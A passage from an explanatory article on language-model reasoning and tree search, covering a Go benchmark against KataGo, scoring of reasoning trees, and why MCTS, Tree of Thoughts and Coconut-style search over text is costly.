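| Kimi-K2.5 | 27.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| KataGo | 49.0 | 46.0 | 43.0 |

Bai and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than KataGo on the easy problems. Gemini's accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, while KataGo's hardly changed. Their conclusion that even frontier language models lag far behind KataGo therefore holds only for the medium and hard problems.

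They also turned the written reasoning into trees and scored each model's search efficiency. The score is high if the correct move appears early and takes up most of the tree. The score tracked accuracy more closely than a token-based measure did, and the direction of the search mattered more than the tree's width or depth.

However, a high score may reflect good heuristics as much as good search, because a model can score well by recognising the right move at once and then elaborating on it, without comparing many alternatives. Bai and colleagues had to build Gemini's trees from summaries, which may leave out much of the reasoning. They also read failed attempts and found that models lost track of the stones or failed to check the opponent's replies, so some failures came from predicting consequences badly.

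### Why tree search over text is expensive

An external program could track the branches, as MCTS did for the multi-action-value model. A chess position has about 35 moves, but a language model can choose from its whole vocabulary at every step. Ma and Rui list 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-32B's vocabulary. A text therefore has 3.5 × 10^15 possible three-token continuations, more than 1,500 times the number of lines in an 8-ply chess search.

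Most of these continuations are nonsense, and the model gives them very low probabilities. But answers are long, so even a few plausible tokens at each step produce an enormous tree. With two choices per step, a 100-token answer could take about 1.3 × 10^30 forms.

*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers adapt MCTS to language model reasoning. Each node stands for a whole reasoning step instead of a token, and the language model proposes only a few steps to try. There is no opponent, and a reward for the quality of the reasoning replaces the win or loss. The program can still use the UCT formula to decide which branch to follow.

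The Tree of Thoughts method limits the tree more strictly. One version keeps only a fixed number of partial solutions at each level (*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, 2026). If the program keeps five and generates five continuations of each, a ten-step solution requires generating 230 steps. The full tree would have about 9.8 million complete solutions.

A search that samples only a few candidate steps can miss the right answer. If the model produces a necessary step 10% of the time, five independent samples will miss it about 59% of the time. Generating a 50-token step also takes 50 forward passes, while AlphaZero can evaluate a new position in one. Adding 800 such steps to a tree would take 40,000 passes, not counting playouts.

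Evaluation is also harder in language models than in chess. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a partial argument has no such result, so the program often relies on a trained reward model. If the reward model overrates a bad step, the search will spend more time on it.

Wei and colleagues note that researchers can train a model on the best solutions from a search so that it learns to produce them without searching, much as AlphaZero's policy network does.

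The Coconut method lets a language model reason in a continuous space instead of writing out each step in words. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, models trained this way can explore several next steps at once, much like a breadth-first search.
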